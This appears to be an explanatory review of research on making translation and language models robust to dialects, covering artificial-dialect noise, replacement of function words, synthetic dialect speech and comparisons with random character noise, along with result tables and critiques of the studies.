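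After adaptation, M2M-100's scores on the standard languages moved by less than a point, while Aya-23 lost 2.5 points on both Hindi and Turkish. Part of Aya-23's loss comes from the fine-tuning itself, since training on unaltered text lowered its scores by 1.5 points on Hindi and 0.8 on Turkish. The worst side effect was on Tagalog, which Aya-23 translated fairly well at first (25.6). Its score fell by 7.4 points after training on altered Indonesian and by 6.5 after training on ordinary Indonesian. Someone who adapts one model for a whole language family should therefore also check the languages that the model already translates well.

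Aya-23's starting scores might also have been somewhat higher with another prompt. Bafna and colleagues used "Translate into English" for every variety, because naming the dialect would help with some varieties more than others. Prompts that named the standard language or the dialect generally raised the original model's scores, by about 2.5 points for Romance and 1.3 for Turkic and Arabic, but lowered them by 0.5 for Indic. The Romance increase is much smaller than the 7.9 points gained from training, but the Turkic increase is nearly half the 2.9 points gained.

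### Which varieties gain

With M2M-100, the shell variant raised scores by 10.5 to 12.2 points for each of the six weak Romance varieties: Lombard, Venetian, Sicilian, Sardinian, Friulian and Ligurian. The eight varieties that M2M-100 officially supports, from French and Spanish to Occitan and Asturian, gained at most 1.1 points. Occitan has no more Wikipedia pages than some of the weak varieties, but M2M-100 had trained on it and already scored 44.6. Artificial dialects of Italian add little for varieties that the model has already trained on.

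Bafna and colleagues tested whether several characteristics of each variety correlated with its gain. Only the starting BLEU score correlated significantly, at −0.52 for Aya-23 and −0.45 for M2M-100, so varieties with lower starting scores tended to gain more. Official support by the model, the number of Wikipedia pages and two measures of closeness to the standard did not correlate significantly with the gain.

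Languages with low starting scores do not always improve, though. M2M-100 started at 2.3 on Samoan, Maori and Fijian, and the shell variant changed these scores by −0.3, +0.6 and +0.6. These languages share too few words with Indonesian for a model to benefit from learning to handle sound changes. Very close varieties also gain little because they hardly differ from Indonesian. Malay, for example, started at 38.7.

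The gains seem to peak at intermediate similarity, where the chrF score between the variety and its standard is about 20 to 30. Decision trees, which split the varieties into groups with similar gains, gave comparable results. M2M-100 gained most on varieties with a low starting score and a chrF above 24.2. Aya-23 gained most on varieties with a low starting score whose sentences took less than 1.75 times as many tokens as the standard ones.

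The peak at moderate distances is plausible but not well established. Bafna and colleagues saw it in a scatter plot but found no significant correlation to confirm it. Every language family except Austronesian also covers only part of the range of distances, so the effect of a moderate distance is hard to separate from the effect of being a Romance language.

Arabic gained least, partly because its FLORES test sets are close to Standard Arabic. An automatic measure of dialectness gave them an average of only 28%, against 59% for another collection covering the same varieties. Bafna and colleagues tried that collection, but its sentences differed so much from the Wikipedia training text that both the original and adapted models scored too low for a useful comparison. The noisers also model Arabic poorly. For the Creoles, the researchers suspect that the mixed sources of the test sentences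 and the small amount of Haitian the models had seen limited the gains. Training on ordinary Haitian first and then on altered Haitian did not materially help.

### How much the settings matter

Because the noisers for endings and function words only apply the sound noiser to particular parts of the text, Bafna and colleagues tested whether the sound noiser would be enough by itself. They turned off the other noisers and tried several values of $\theta_p$ on the Indic family. At the best value, M2M-100 gained about as much as with the full cloud variant. They conclude that the model mostly learns to decode sound changes, wherever they occur in a word or sentence.

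This is convenient because tuning one rate takes only a handful of training runs, far fewer than tuning three together. They recommend trying the default settings and also tuning $\theta_p$ for the family in question. But they tested only one family, in which Hindi's relatives differ from it mainly in the forms of function words and endings, and the best value may be harder to find for other families.

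Other settings made little difference.

- Raising the cloud's upper limits to 0.2 for sounds and 0.8 for endings changed the results only slightly for the Indic, Turkic and Creole families.
- Five, ten or twenty distances gave nearly the same scores for the Indic family.
- More training text or a second pass through it helped a few varieties slightly.
- With training text from IndicCorp, another collection, plain fine-tuning lowered M2M-100's average over Hindi and its relatives from 17.3 to 15.9, but altered text still raised it to 20.7.

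The appendix gives identical figures for another collection, the text used to train NLLB. One of the two tables is probably a copying mistake, so the evidence for other training texts may be weaker than it seems.

Starting from two languages instead of one was more useful. For Aya-23, the researchers split the 100,000 sentences between two languages, adding French to Italian, Uzbek to Turkish and Tunisian to Standard Arabic, and altered both halves. On a sample of 300 test sentences, the score for Moroccan Arabic rose from 19.7 to 23.8, probably because Tunisian is closely related to it, and Catalan rose from 33.4 to 35.8. Venetian fell from 32.7 to 31.0, and the Turkic average did not change. However, the Moroccan gain depends on translated Tunisian text, and many language families have no second language with that much data.

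### Replacing dialect words with standard ones

Data-to-model adaptation builds on the earlier finding that much of BLOOMZ's loss on languages related to Hindi came from function words. A short list can cover these words.

1. The researchers collect pairs of dialect and standard words from dictionaries and lists of basic vocabulary.
2. These sources contain few function words, so a program extracts more pairs from translated sentences by finding words that regularly occur in the same sentence pairs.
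3. A dialect word counts as a function word if its standard equivalent is on the list of function words for the standard language.
4. Before translation, the program swaps each listed dialect word for its standard equivalent, in the same position.

The last step relies on related varieties having similar word order. In a Sicilian sentence, *ntâ cademia svidisi* becomes *nella cademia svidisi*, with only the first word changed to Italian. M2M-100 copied the original phrase into its output but translated the changed one as "at the Swedish Academy". Replacing *kaya* with Indonesian *seperti* ("like") also corrected its translation of the Javanese phrase it had rendered as "rich a handful of other experts".

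The table compares the average gains on weak varieties, in BLEU points, with and without training on artificial dialects.

| Method | M2M-100 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace function words | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Replace content words | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Replace both | +4.7 | +0.2 |
| Cloud training only | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| Cloud training, replace function words | +6.1 | +4.1 |
| Cloud training, replace content words | +3.4 | +1.7 |
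| Cloud training, replace both | +5.8 | +2.9 |

Replacing function words helped most in the Indic family, where M2M-100's score rose from 7.7 to 23.0 on Maithili and from 15.2 to 29.1 on Chhattisgarhi. It did better than any training on artificial dialects for every Indic variety and both models.

Replacing content words helped little, even though unfamiliar content words did more damage than unfamiliar function words at the same rate in the BLOOMZ experiments. Those experiments used invented content words, whereas the content words of a real dialect are mostly cognates that a model can often work out. Replacing dialect content words with standard words from a dictionary also introduces mistakes, because many content words have several senses and near-synonyms, and the right choice depends on context. Even with a large, carefully made Sicilian–Italian dictionary, Bafna and colleagues improved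 M2M-100's score by only 1.6 points when they replaced content words, compared with 8.5 for function words.

With M2M-100, replacing both content and function words did better than replacing function words alone for the Romance (9.8 against 8.0), Creole (5.6 against 3.7) and Turkic (3.0 against 1.0) varieties. Swapping the dialect words directly for English ones instead made the translations considerably worse, presumably because models seldom see sentences that mix a dialect with English.

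### When replacing words does harm

Replacing function words lowered M2M-100's score by 13.0 points on French and 14.9 on Portuguese. The model already handles these languages well, and French with Italian articles and prepositions is less like its training data than ordinary French. Bafna and colleagues found that the swaps hurt well-supported languages even when the word list was clean and every swap was correct. Because the swaps happen at translation time, a user can leave them out for such languages. The swaps can also hurt weakly supported varieties. Cebuano, which started at 22.2, lost 9.5 points.

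The method also depends on how well the model handles the standard language. Swapping words into Haitian helped M2M-100, which scored 39.7 on Haitian, and raised its score on Saint Lucian Patois by about 7 points. The same swaps lowered Aya-23's average score on the Creoles by 3.3 points, because it could barely handle Haitian.

The word lists contain many errors. Three of the researchers checked 100 entries for each of four language pairs. The paper's main text reports that 83.6% of the entries were function words and that 56.5% of those were translated correctly, but a table in the appendix swaps the two figures. Only the table fits the Bhojpuri results. If 97.9% of the Bhojpuri entries were function words and 51.6% of those were translated correctly, as the main text's version implies, at most about 53% of all entries could be correct, but the recorded figure is 74.7%. It seems, then,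 that only a little over half the listed words were function words, but that most of those were translated correctly.

An example in the software package from Bafna and colleagues shows the effect of such errors. The Catalan *És important fer que la traducció automàtica sigui robusta a la variació dialectal* means "It is important to make machine translation robust to dialectal variation". After the swaps it begins *Sta important fer che lo traducció*, with *sta* ("stays") where Italian would use *è* ("is"). The verb *sigui* ("be") becomes *in* ("in"), and the article *la*, which is the same in Italian, becomes *lo* in one place and *i* in another. M2M-100 already translates Catalan well, so the damage is greater than the benefit. For Maithili, even noisy lists helped, and M2M-100 scored 9 points lower when the noisiest dictionaries were left out.

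The program finds words by the spaces between them, so it cannot replace grammatical markers attached to other words, such as Turkish endings or the Egyptian Arabic prefix *bi-*. It replaced 43.1% of the words in Austronesian text, 38.5% in Romance and 33.4% in Indic, but only 16.3% in Arabic and 15% in Turkic.

Many of the function-word pairs in the word lists come from the development part of FLORES-200, about a thousand translated sentences of the same kind as the test sentences, so the lists probably cover the test vocabulary better than they would cover text messages. One could also fine-tune the model directly on those sentences, but *DialUp!* does not compare its method with that option. The package does include function-word lists for 45 language pairs, so users of those varieties need no translated sentences of their own.

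### Combining the two methods

The best results come from training on artificial dialects and then replacing function words in the input. This combination gained 6.1 points with M2M-100 and 4.1 with Aya-23 on weak varieties. Across all varieties, the average gains were 3.8 and 2.2.

How well the two methods complement each other depends on the language family. For Romance varieties with M2M-100, cloud training alone gained 9.1 points, function words alone 8.0, and both together 14.1. For Indic varieties, the gains were 5.4, 12.0 and 13.0, so training added only one point to the gain from the word list. This fits the noise rates estimated for the relatives of Hindi, where little is left to decode after the list has handled the function words. In the Romance family, a model still has to recognize many changed content words.

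Training on artificial dialects gave smaller but steadier improvements than replacing words, and put most varieties ahead of the best baseline. Replacing words produced some of the largest gains and also the largest losses. Only training is possible for an unknown dialect, but it makes sense to try both methods for a known dialect with a poor starting score.

### How good the translations become

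Even the combined method leaves most weak varieties far behind their standard languages. The table shows M2M-100's average BLEU scores. The Creole row covers only the three varieties with available word lists.

| Family | Score on the standard language | Weak varieties before | Weak varieties with both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | 33.4 | 12.6 | 25.6 |
| Romance | 30.8 | 9.6 | 23.7 |
| Arabic | 29.6 | 20.2 | 21.5 |
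| Austronesian | 38.9 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Creole | 39.7 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Turkic | 33.3 | 5.0 | 7.3 |

At these scores, a reader could get the gist of many Indic and Romance sentences, but most of the Turkic translations and many of the Austronesian and Creole ones are still unusable.

The improved translations can also mislead. One Bhojpuri test sentence says that ZMapp, an Ebola treatment, prevented fewer deaths than hoped. The original model produced confused text about HIV/AIDS. After training on artificial dialects, the model's translation was clear and on topic, but it described ZMapp as "a very beneficial outcome in preventing deaths", the opposite of what the source says.

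In a sentence from Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, a Swedish Academy official announces that the Nobel committee has given up trying to reach Bob Dylan. The original model copied nearly all of it. The adapted model wrote fluent English but called the official "the director of Bob Dylan's committee". For a Maithili sentence, replacing function words changed the output from a string of random letters to English, but the output said "this was a bad team" where the reference has "this was the team to beat".

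A reader can see that a copied sentence is untranslated but cannot notice fluent errors like these. The fluent version gets a higher BLEU score because it shares more words with the reference. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the improved translations may still not be usable or coherent. They did not have people rate the translations, so it is unclear how often the adapted models replace an obvious failure with an error that readers would miss.

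Nobody seems to have repeated these translation tests on a newer model. Current models start from higher scores on many of the 49 varieties, and the correlation between starting score and gain suggests that they would gain less.

### Artificial dialects in speech

Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026), in *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, applied a similar idea to speech, where translated recordings of dialect speakers are even scarcer than dialect text. The researchers asked a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite transcripts of standard speech in a randomly chosen regional dialect. A speech synthesizer trained on the standard language then read the dialect text aloud in a standard accent. The English translation of the standard transcript served as the correct answer.

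Unlike the noisers, the language model that does the rewriting imitates named dialects, including their words and grammar, so it must have already learned something about them. The method uses no dialect recordings, but it cannot prepare a system for a dialect the language model has never learned.

The system under test combined a speech recognizer, Whisper, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Only the 18.4-million-parameter network that connects them learned from the new data. The tests used real recordings of 20 Japanese, 8 Swiss German and 8 Chinese dialects, with scores in BLEU. One version trained on an equal amount of synthetic speech in the standard language, to separate the effect of dialect from that of more data.

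| Training data and output | Japanese | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real standard speech only | 24.21 | 22.37 | 11.61 |
| Plus synthetic standard speech | 25.38 | 31.57 | 11.72 |
| Plus pseudo-dialect speech | 26.24 | 32.47 | 11.67 |
| Plus pseudo-dialect speech, transcript first | 27.67 | 29.81 | 16.30 |
| Plus pseudo-dialect speech, standard text first | 28.26 | 30.73 | 16.37 |

German improved by 10.1 points, of which synthetic standard speech accounts for 9.2 and the dialect features for only 0.90. The German training set was by far the smallest, with 0.4 million recordings against 2.6 million for Japanese and 3 million for Chinese, so the system probably benefited from more speech of any kind. In Japanese, the dialect features added 0.86 points. Both dialect gains were statistically significant but small next to those *DialUp!* reports for the weak Romance varieties.

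Pseudo-dialect speech made no difference in Chinese. Mitsumori and colleagues attribute this to the writing system. Chinese characters do not show how a dialect pronounces them, so a standard synthesizer gives them their standard pronunciation, and the "dialect" speech sounds much like Mandarin.

The score for Chinese rose from 11.67 to 16.37 when the system had to write the sentence in standard Chinese before translating it. This resembles data-to-model adaptation, except that the model does the conversion itself. The researchers argue that the standard text connects the input to what the language model knows best. But asking for a transcript of the dialect instead gave almost the same result for Chinese, 16.30, so the gain there may come from having any written version. For German, writing the standard text first lowered the score from 32.47 to 30.73, probably because mistakes in the intermediate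 text carried over into the translation. All the systems that wrote an intermediate text had trained on pseudo-dialect speech, so the experiment cannot show whether they needed that training.

Some of the Japanese errors show the limits of the synthetic data. The system learned a Kyoto expression for "ran out of", which it had previously mistaken for "bought". But it never learned *gameru*, "to pick up" in the Kanazawa dialect, because the language model never used the word where it should have. It also failed to recognize the ordinary word *aka* ("red") in a Tsugaru accent, which a standard synthesizer cannot produce.

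### Other work since *DialUp!*

Several later projects use language models or rules to imitate one known dialect. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025) gave a language model rules for the sounds, endings and word order of Hutsul, a Ukrainian dialect of the Carpathians, and had it write dialect versions of sentences. It then discarded pairs whose words did not line up well enough, which left 52,142 synthetic pairs for training. Unlike the noisers, this method covers word order, but its rules came from a linguist's description of Hutsul, and many dialects have no such description.

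*DialectS2S* (2026) reports that a spoken dialogue model trained with synthesized dialect data produced intelligible speech in the right dialect for three Chinese dialects. This result is more encouraging than the one for Chinese translation, though it concerns speaking a dialect as well as understanding it.

*INDIC DIALECT* (2026) goes further in adapting data to the model by converting whole dialect sentences, instead of single words, into standard Hindi or Odia. It uses 13,000 real sentence pairs in 11 dialects, compiled by hand. The best system reached a BLEU score of 61.32, compared with 23.36 for the baseline. These scores are not comparable to scores for translation into English, because they measure agreement with a standard sentence that already shares many words with the dialect one.

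Srivastava and Chiang reused the noisers most directly. They trained Llama-2 on running text altered by the sound noiser, then tested it on classification and labelling tasks. This training raised the average dialect score in seven of nine combinations of language and task, but random letter noise, which had barely improved translation in *DialUp!*, gave the best score in six of the nine.

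## Whether the noise has to imitate real dialects

The two experiments that trained models with these noisers gave conflicting results. Bafna and colleagues raised translation scores by several BLEU points with artificial dialects and hardly at all with random letter changes. Srivastava and Chiang usually got better classification results from random changes than from the sound noiser. Random noise is easier to produce because it needs only an alphabet, while the noisers need a table of letters and sounds for each language and labeled text for finding function words.

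The case for imitating dialects rests on three claims:

1. Dialects differ from the standard in regular ways.
2. A model can learn to undo regular changes.
3. Random noise does not teach a model to do this.

### How much of the regularity a model can see

Dialects are regular enough for the first claim to hold, even though some sound changes don't affect every word and many writers don't follow a fixed spelling. But the rules of an artificial dialect match those of a real one only by chance, so a model can transfer only general knowledge from one to the other, such as which letters tend to replace which.

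Unlike random noise, the noisers are consistent, because each change applies wherever its string occurs, and plausible, because *g* can turn into *k* but not into *m*. The consistency may be hard for a model to detect in fine-tuning for translation. The model processes one sentence pair at a time, and few three-letter strings occur twice in a sentence of 20 words. Other sentences may also come from artificial dialects with conflicting rules.

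Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tested whether models benefit from consistency alone. They gave each model a prompt with solved examples of a task and replaced a share of the vocabulary with other tokens. In one version, a token always had the same replacement, so that "school" became "apple" every time. In the other, the same tokens were replaced at random each time they occurred, so there was no mapping to learn.

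With 20 examples and 60% of the vocabulary affected, Llama-3.1 8B classified product reviews correctly 72.3% of the time in the consistent version and 64.7% in the inconsistent one. Across four models and four tasks, the consistent version scored about 3.3 points higher on average and was ahead in 13 of the 16 combinations. For the reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. The gap was no larger for a 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one.

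So models learn a little from regular changes when a prompt repeats them often enough. The test is harder than understanding a dialect, because "apple" gives no hint that it means "school", whereas most dialect words resemble their standard counterparts. But the result is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-5.1 failed to undo a fixed letter-for-letter substitution. Models seem much better at recognizing a word that looks familiar than at working out a rule.

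### What random noise taught earlier models

Research on random noise began with misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and inserted them into test sentences. The BLEU score of one German–English system fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Training the system on scrambled words and keyboard slips raised its score on real errors only to 15.6, while training it on real errors raised the score to 34.6. The 34.6 overstates the improvement, because some of the same misspellings occurred in both the training and test text.

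Belinkov and Bisk then read about 40 of the German errors. Of these, 34% came from pronunciation, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* ("nevertheless"), and another 32% were omitted letters. Their artificial noise produced neither kind directly. They concluded that making good artificial errors would probably require knowledge of sounds and of the language, which is an early argument for plausible noise.

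Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got much better results from random noise by changing its composition. They deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter in 40% of the words, using the four operations in equal shares. This raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3 on the German text with the most real errors and lowered it by 0.7 points on clean text. Leaving deletions out of the mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, insertions by 4.5, substitutions by 3.1 and swaps by only 0.3. Belinkov and Bisk had used no deletions or insertions, which probably explains why their random noise failed. Random noise can prepare a system for errors it does not copy, but it has to change the length of words.

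The same training made almost no difference to the translation of Reddit posts. French-to-English BLEU rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and English-to-French fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Karpukhin and colleagues explain that such posts differ from standard text more in vocabulary, style and grammar than in spelling. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019), by another group, reports that imitating the noise of social media itself recovered part of the lost quality.

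Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, added random noise to German training data by changing one letter in 10–15% of the words. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on this data to label parts of speech. Its accuracy on Swiss German rose from 50.7% to 72.8%. The noise did not help for unrelated pairs such as German and Karelian.

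Their error analysis suggests why. Without noise, the model had learned that an unknown word is probably a name, an adjective or a foreign word. The Swiss German article *d* ("the") occurred in the German training data only as a French word, so the model labeled it as foreign. Noise turned some articles and adverbs into unknown words too, so the model learned to rely on the neighbouring words. The noise doesn't have to change words in regular ways to have this effect. Aepli and Sennrich also tried more linguistically motivated replacements and found no big effect, though they mention this only in a footnote.

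In *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) used much heavier noise to train BERT to recognize what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. They added a second copy of the training data with one letter changed in every word. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 94.6% on Swiss German and from 59.5% to 90.4% on South Tyrolean. The noise did not help BERT identify the topic of Moldavian news or the sentiment of Latin American tweets. They concluded that the noise works best when a task depends on surface cues and the two varieties share many words.

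In one comparison, translation systems trained with plausible letter changes did better than those trained with random changes at the same rate. In *SELECTNOISE*, Brahma, Maurya and Desarkar (2023) trained systems from scratch on Hindi or Spanish bitext and altered 5–10% of the letters. To find plausible changes, they compared word fragments in the standard language with fragments from about 1,000 sentences of each related variety. From Hindi *tīvī* and Bhojpuri *tībī* ("TV"), for example, their program learned that *v* may become *b*. The table shows average chrF scores for translation into English.

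| Varieties | No noise | Random changes | Changes found in related varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight relatives of Hindi | 37.2 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Four relatives of Spanish | 36.9 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| All 12 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 41.3 |

Random noise accounts for nearly all of the gain in the Spanish group but less than a third of it in the Hindi group. The plausible noise drew on real text in the varieties that Brahma and colleagues then tested, an advantage the noisers lack.

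Later models may need less of this training. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) estimated how many COMET points a system loses when two letters are swapped in every source word. From German to English, an older single-pair system lost 65.8 points, Meta's NLLB lost 18.2 and GPT-3.5 lost only 4.4. In an English-to-French test, M2M-100, the translation model in *DialUp!*, degraded nearly as much as the older systems, but an NLLB model of similar size did not.

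### Six training conditions for Llama-2

Srivastava and Chiang returned to the question in August 2026 with a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 (2023). They continued its pretraining on German, Italian and Arabic web text, which means that the model went on learning to predict running text. They compared six conditions:

- **Untrained:** Llama-2 as released.
- **Unaltered text:** further training on ordinary web text.
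- **Split tokens:** the tokenizer sometimes splits a word in an unusual place, such as *heute* into *he* and *ute*, but the letters stay the same.
- **Replaced tokens:** random tokens replace up to 5% of the original ones.
- **Character noise:** a word may have one letter inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped with its neighbour.
- **Sound noise:** the sound noiser alters the text.

They ran each kind of training three times with different random seeds. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors, using only standard-language examples. The tasks were recognizing a user's intent, finding names, identifying topics, judging sentiment, and slot filling (labeling the words in a request that carry details such as a time or a song title).

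The researchers matched the strength of sound noise and token splitting to character noise by counting tokens, so the conditions are comparable only in token count. By the formula used earlier for word changes, sound noise altered about 34% of six-letter German words across the whole training text, whereas character noise altered about 25% of words and never more than one letter in each. The matching also gave some German documents noise rates far above those of any real dialect, which makes it hard to call the noise "plausible".

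The table gives the average scores on dialects, with accuracy for intent, topic and sentiment and F1 for names and slots.

| Task | Untrained | Unaltered text | Split tokens | Replaced tokens | Character noise | Sound noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German intent | 61.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | **71.2** | 67.4 |
| German slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 17.0 | **18.7** | 16.9 |
| German names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | **45.7** | 45.1 |
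| Italian intent | 70.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 | **76.5** | 75.5 |
| Italian slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 20.1 | **21.1** | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Italian names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 | **55.6** | 51.6 |
| Arabic topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 | **77.6** | 76.4 |
| Arabic sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | **59.4** | 58.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Arabic names | 50.3 | **54.0** | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| Mean gain | | +2.8 | +2.2 | +2.8 | **+4.3** | +2.7 |

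Character noise was best in six of the nine settings and beat sound noise in eight. On Italian intent and Arabic sentiment, the two differ by less than the spread between training runs. The average also hides variation within German. In finding names, sound noise matched or beat character noise on Bavarian, Kölsch, Luxembourgish and Pennsylvania Dutch, but did clearly worse on Alsatian and Limburgish. These test sets have only 100 sentences per dialect.

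Unaltered German, Italian or Arabic text produced about two thirds of the gain that character noise did. On the three German tasks, character noise beat unaltered text by an average of 3.8 points and sound noise by 1.7. On the six others, character noise was ahead by an average of only 0.3 points, and sound noise was 1.1 points behind. The experiment therefore shows a clear benefit from noise mainly for German, whose dialects in these test sets differ from the standard largely in spelling.

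A smaller check used Qwen2-7B (2024), which had seen much more multilingual text in its original training. Further training on unaltered text lowered its dialect scores on four of six tasks, so it had little left to learn from ordinary German and Arabic. Training with character noise raised German intent recognition from 61.9 to 70.3 and Arabic sentiment from 62.2 to 67.9. On names, the model without further training scored slightly higher in both languages. Srivastava and Chiang ran this check with only one seed and without sound noise, so it supports character noise but not the claim that it beats plausible noise.

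### Closer representations and better prediction

Srivastava and Chiang also looked for what had changed inside the models. They compared the model's vectors for matched standard and dialect sentences using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical. They measured how well each model predicts text in bits per character, where lower values mean better prediction.

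| Measure | Untrained | Unaltered text | Split tokens | Replaced tokens | Character noise | Sound noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, German | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| Similarity, Italian | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.871 | 0.903 | 0.930 | 0.911 |
| Similarity, Arabic | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Bits per character, German dialects | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
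| Bits per character, Italian dialects | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Bits per character, Arabic dialects | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Character noise brought standard and dialect sentences closest together. This helps a classifier that has seen only standard sentences, because a dialect sentence is represented close to its standard counterpart. Without noise training, Llama-2 classified the South Tyrolean *stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah* ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking, but the model trained with character noise recognized it as a request for an alarm.

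Srivastava and Chiang then correlated each model's gains on the tasks with the two measures. For character noise, the gains correlated with higher similarity (0.81) but not with prediction (0.01). The pattern was similar for sound noise (0.70 and 0.08). For unaltered text, split tokens and replaced tokens, the gains correlated moderately with better prediction (0.37 to 0.41) and not significantly with similarity. They conclude that similar scores can come from two different mechanisms.

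The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Split and replaced tokens did not improve prediction of German or Italian dialects, so better prediction can hardly explain the gains they produced on those dialects. The similarity correlations are based on only 11 dialects, seven of them Arabic. Similarity for Arabic started at 0.989 and could barely rise, so the high correlations may largely reflect a contrast between Arabic and the other two languages.

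Character noise and sound noise seem to work in the same way. With both, the model learns to give a misspelled word nearly the same representation as the familiar spelling. It can learn this without any rule for converting one spelling into the other, which weakens the claim that the changes have to be regular.

On the tasks other than slot filling, all kinds of training corrected many more of the untrained model's errors than they introduced. In slot filling, they introduced more wrong word labels than they corrected, yet the F1 score on dialects rose. Counting corrections gives every word the same weight, while this form of F1 averages over the types of label, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A model can therefore mislabel several more ordinary words and still raise its F1 by finding a few more song titles.

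The slot scores are also too low to show much about dialect. Even on Standard German, the untrained model reached only 30.8, and every kind of training lowered this by about two points. The classifier used only the vector of each word's first token, which may partly explain the low scores. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for *he* in *heinte* contains no information about the rest of the word.

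### Why the two experiments disagree

Two studies disagree even about a single variety, Sicilian. In Bafna and colleagues' study, M2M-100 gained more than 10 BLEU points on Sicilian from artificial dialects of Italian, while random noise added only 0.6 on average for the Romance varieties. In Srivastava and Chiang's study, Llama-2 scored 57.8 at finding names in Sicilian after training on unaltered text, 61.0 after training with character noise and 56.2 after training with sound noise.

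Task differences explain some of this. An intent classifier uses an average of the vectors in a sentence, so a few recognizable words may be enough, whereas every word matters in translation, as in the BLOOMZ experiments. But the task cannot explain all of it, because random noise did help translation for Brahma and colleagues and, with misspellings, for Karpukhin and colleagues.

The training also differed. Srivastava and Chiang used up to 82 million tokens of running text, and their model had to predict the altered words. Bafna and colleagues used sentence pairs that always matched altered input with correct English. Random noise failed for Bafna and colleagues, although a result from Aepli and Sennrich suggests that it might work better in task data like theirs. When Aepli and Sennrich added noise only to BERT's continued pretraining on German, accuracy on Swiss German rose from 52.1%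 to 53.9%, whereas noise in the labeled training data added about 20 points.

A weak baseline is a more likely reason. Apart from replacing one whole word in a thousand, the random noise in *DialUp!* only substituted letters. Karpukhin and colleagues found that substitutions alone slightly lowered the score on real errors, and that deletions were the most useful type of noise. Srivastava and Chiang's character noise contains deletions and insertions, so in one way it is closer to real dialects than the sound noiser, which rarely changes the length of a word.

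The random noise in *DialUp!* also left most function words unchanged. At a rate of 5% per letter, it changed about 14% of three-letter words. The full set of noisers changed about 57% of three-letter function words, which cause much of the trouble in real dialects. However, Bafna and colleagues tried other rates of random noise on the Indic family, with little effect, and the sound noiser alone, at its best rate, matched the full set there. This suggests that the plausibility of the changes contributes something, at least for relatives of Hindi. Brahma and colleagues' results for the same family also suggest this.

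Consistency probably matters least. Documents in Srivastava and Chiang's training text could be more than 500 German words long, enough for a model to detect that a change recurs, yet sound noise still performed worse than noise whose changes never recur. The noise rates were unrealistically high, though, which may have hidden some benefit of consistency.

On balance, random noise teaches models something useful for classification and at least something for translation. Plausible noise does seem to work better for translation, but a well-made random baseline would probably narrow the gap that Bafna and colleagues report. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of noise on a model from 2025 or 2026.

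### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, an experiment would use the same model, sentence pairs and test varieties throughout and vary only the noise. Every kind of noise would have to change the same share of function words and the same share of content words, which neither study ensured. Five training texts would separate the properties that the existing comparisons mix.

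| Training text | Same change throughout a dialect | New letters | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | no changes | none | unchanged |
| Sound noiser | yes | similar sounds | mostly unchanged |
| Consistent random letters | yes | any letter | mostly unchanged |
| Similar sounds, drawn afresh each time | no | similar sounds | mostly unchanged |
| Character noise | no | any letter | often changed |

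If consistent random letter substitutions did as well as the sound noiser, choosing similar sounds would be unnecessary. If similar sounds chosen anew each time did as well, consistency would be unnecessary. If character noise beat them all, the noisers' main fault would be that they keep words the same length, and the obvious next step would be to add deletions and insertions to the sound noiser.

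Running the same models on translation and on intent recognition would show how much the results depend on the task. Three runs for each text, in both the Romance and the Indic family, would make 30 training runs. Bafna and colleagues needed three hours per run, so each model tested would take about 90 hours on one GPU.

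## Differences in grammar and word order

The noisers, and the random noise that researchers compare them with, keep the words of a sentence in their original order, but real dialects often rearrange them. When asking a man his name, speakers put the question word first in Modern Standard Arabic (*mā ismuka*) and last in Egyptian Arabic (*ismak ēh*). "I'm cooking soup" is *ich koche Suppe* in Standard German, but many speakers of colloquial German say *ich bin Suppe am kochen*, which has two more words and splits the verb into two parts. No setting of the four noise rates can produce either change.

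### Why the noisers leave grammar out

Bafna and colleagues deliberately left out syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. Their generator models a dialect by its distance from the standard, which can grow smoothly. They argue that syntax doesn't fit this model. It offers far fewer possible changes than sounds or words do, because 10 to 15 features can describe a language's core syntax, and few of them differ between languages in the same family.

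Both arguments hold for basic word order. Hindi and Maithili both put the verb after the object, and Spanish and Galician both put it before the object. The word replacement in *DialUp!* relies on this kind of shared word order.

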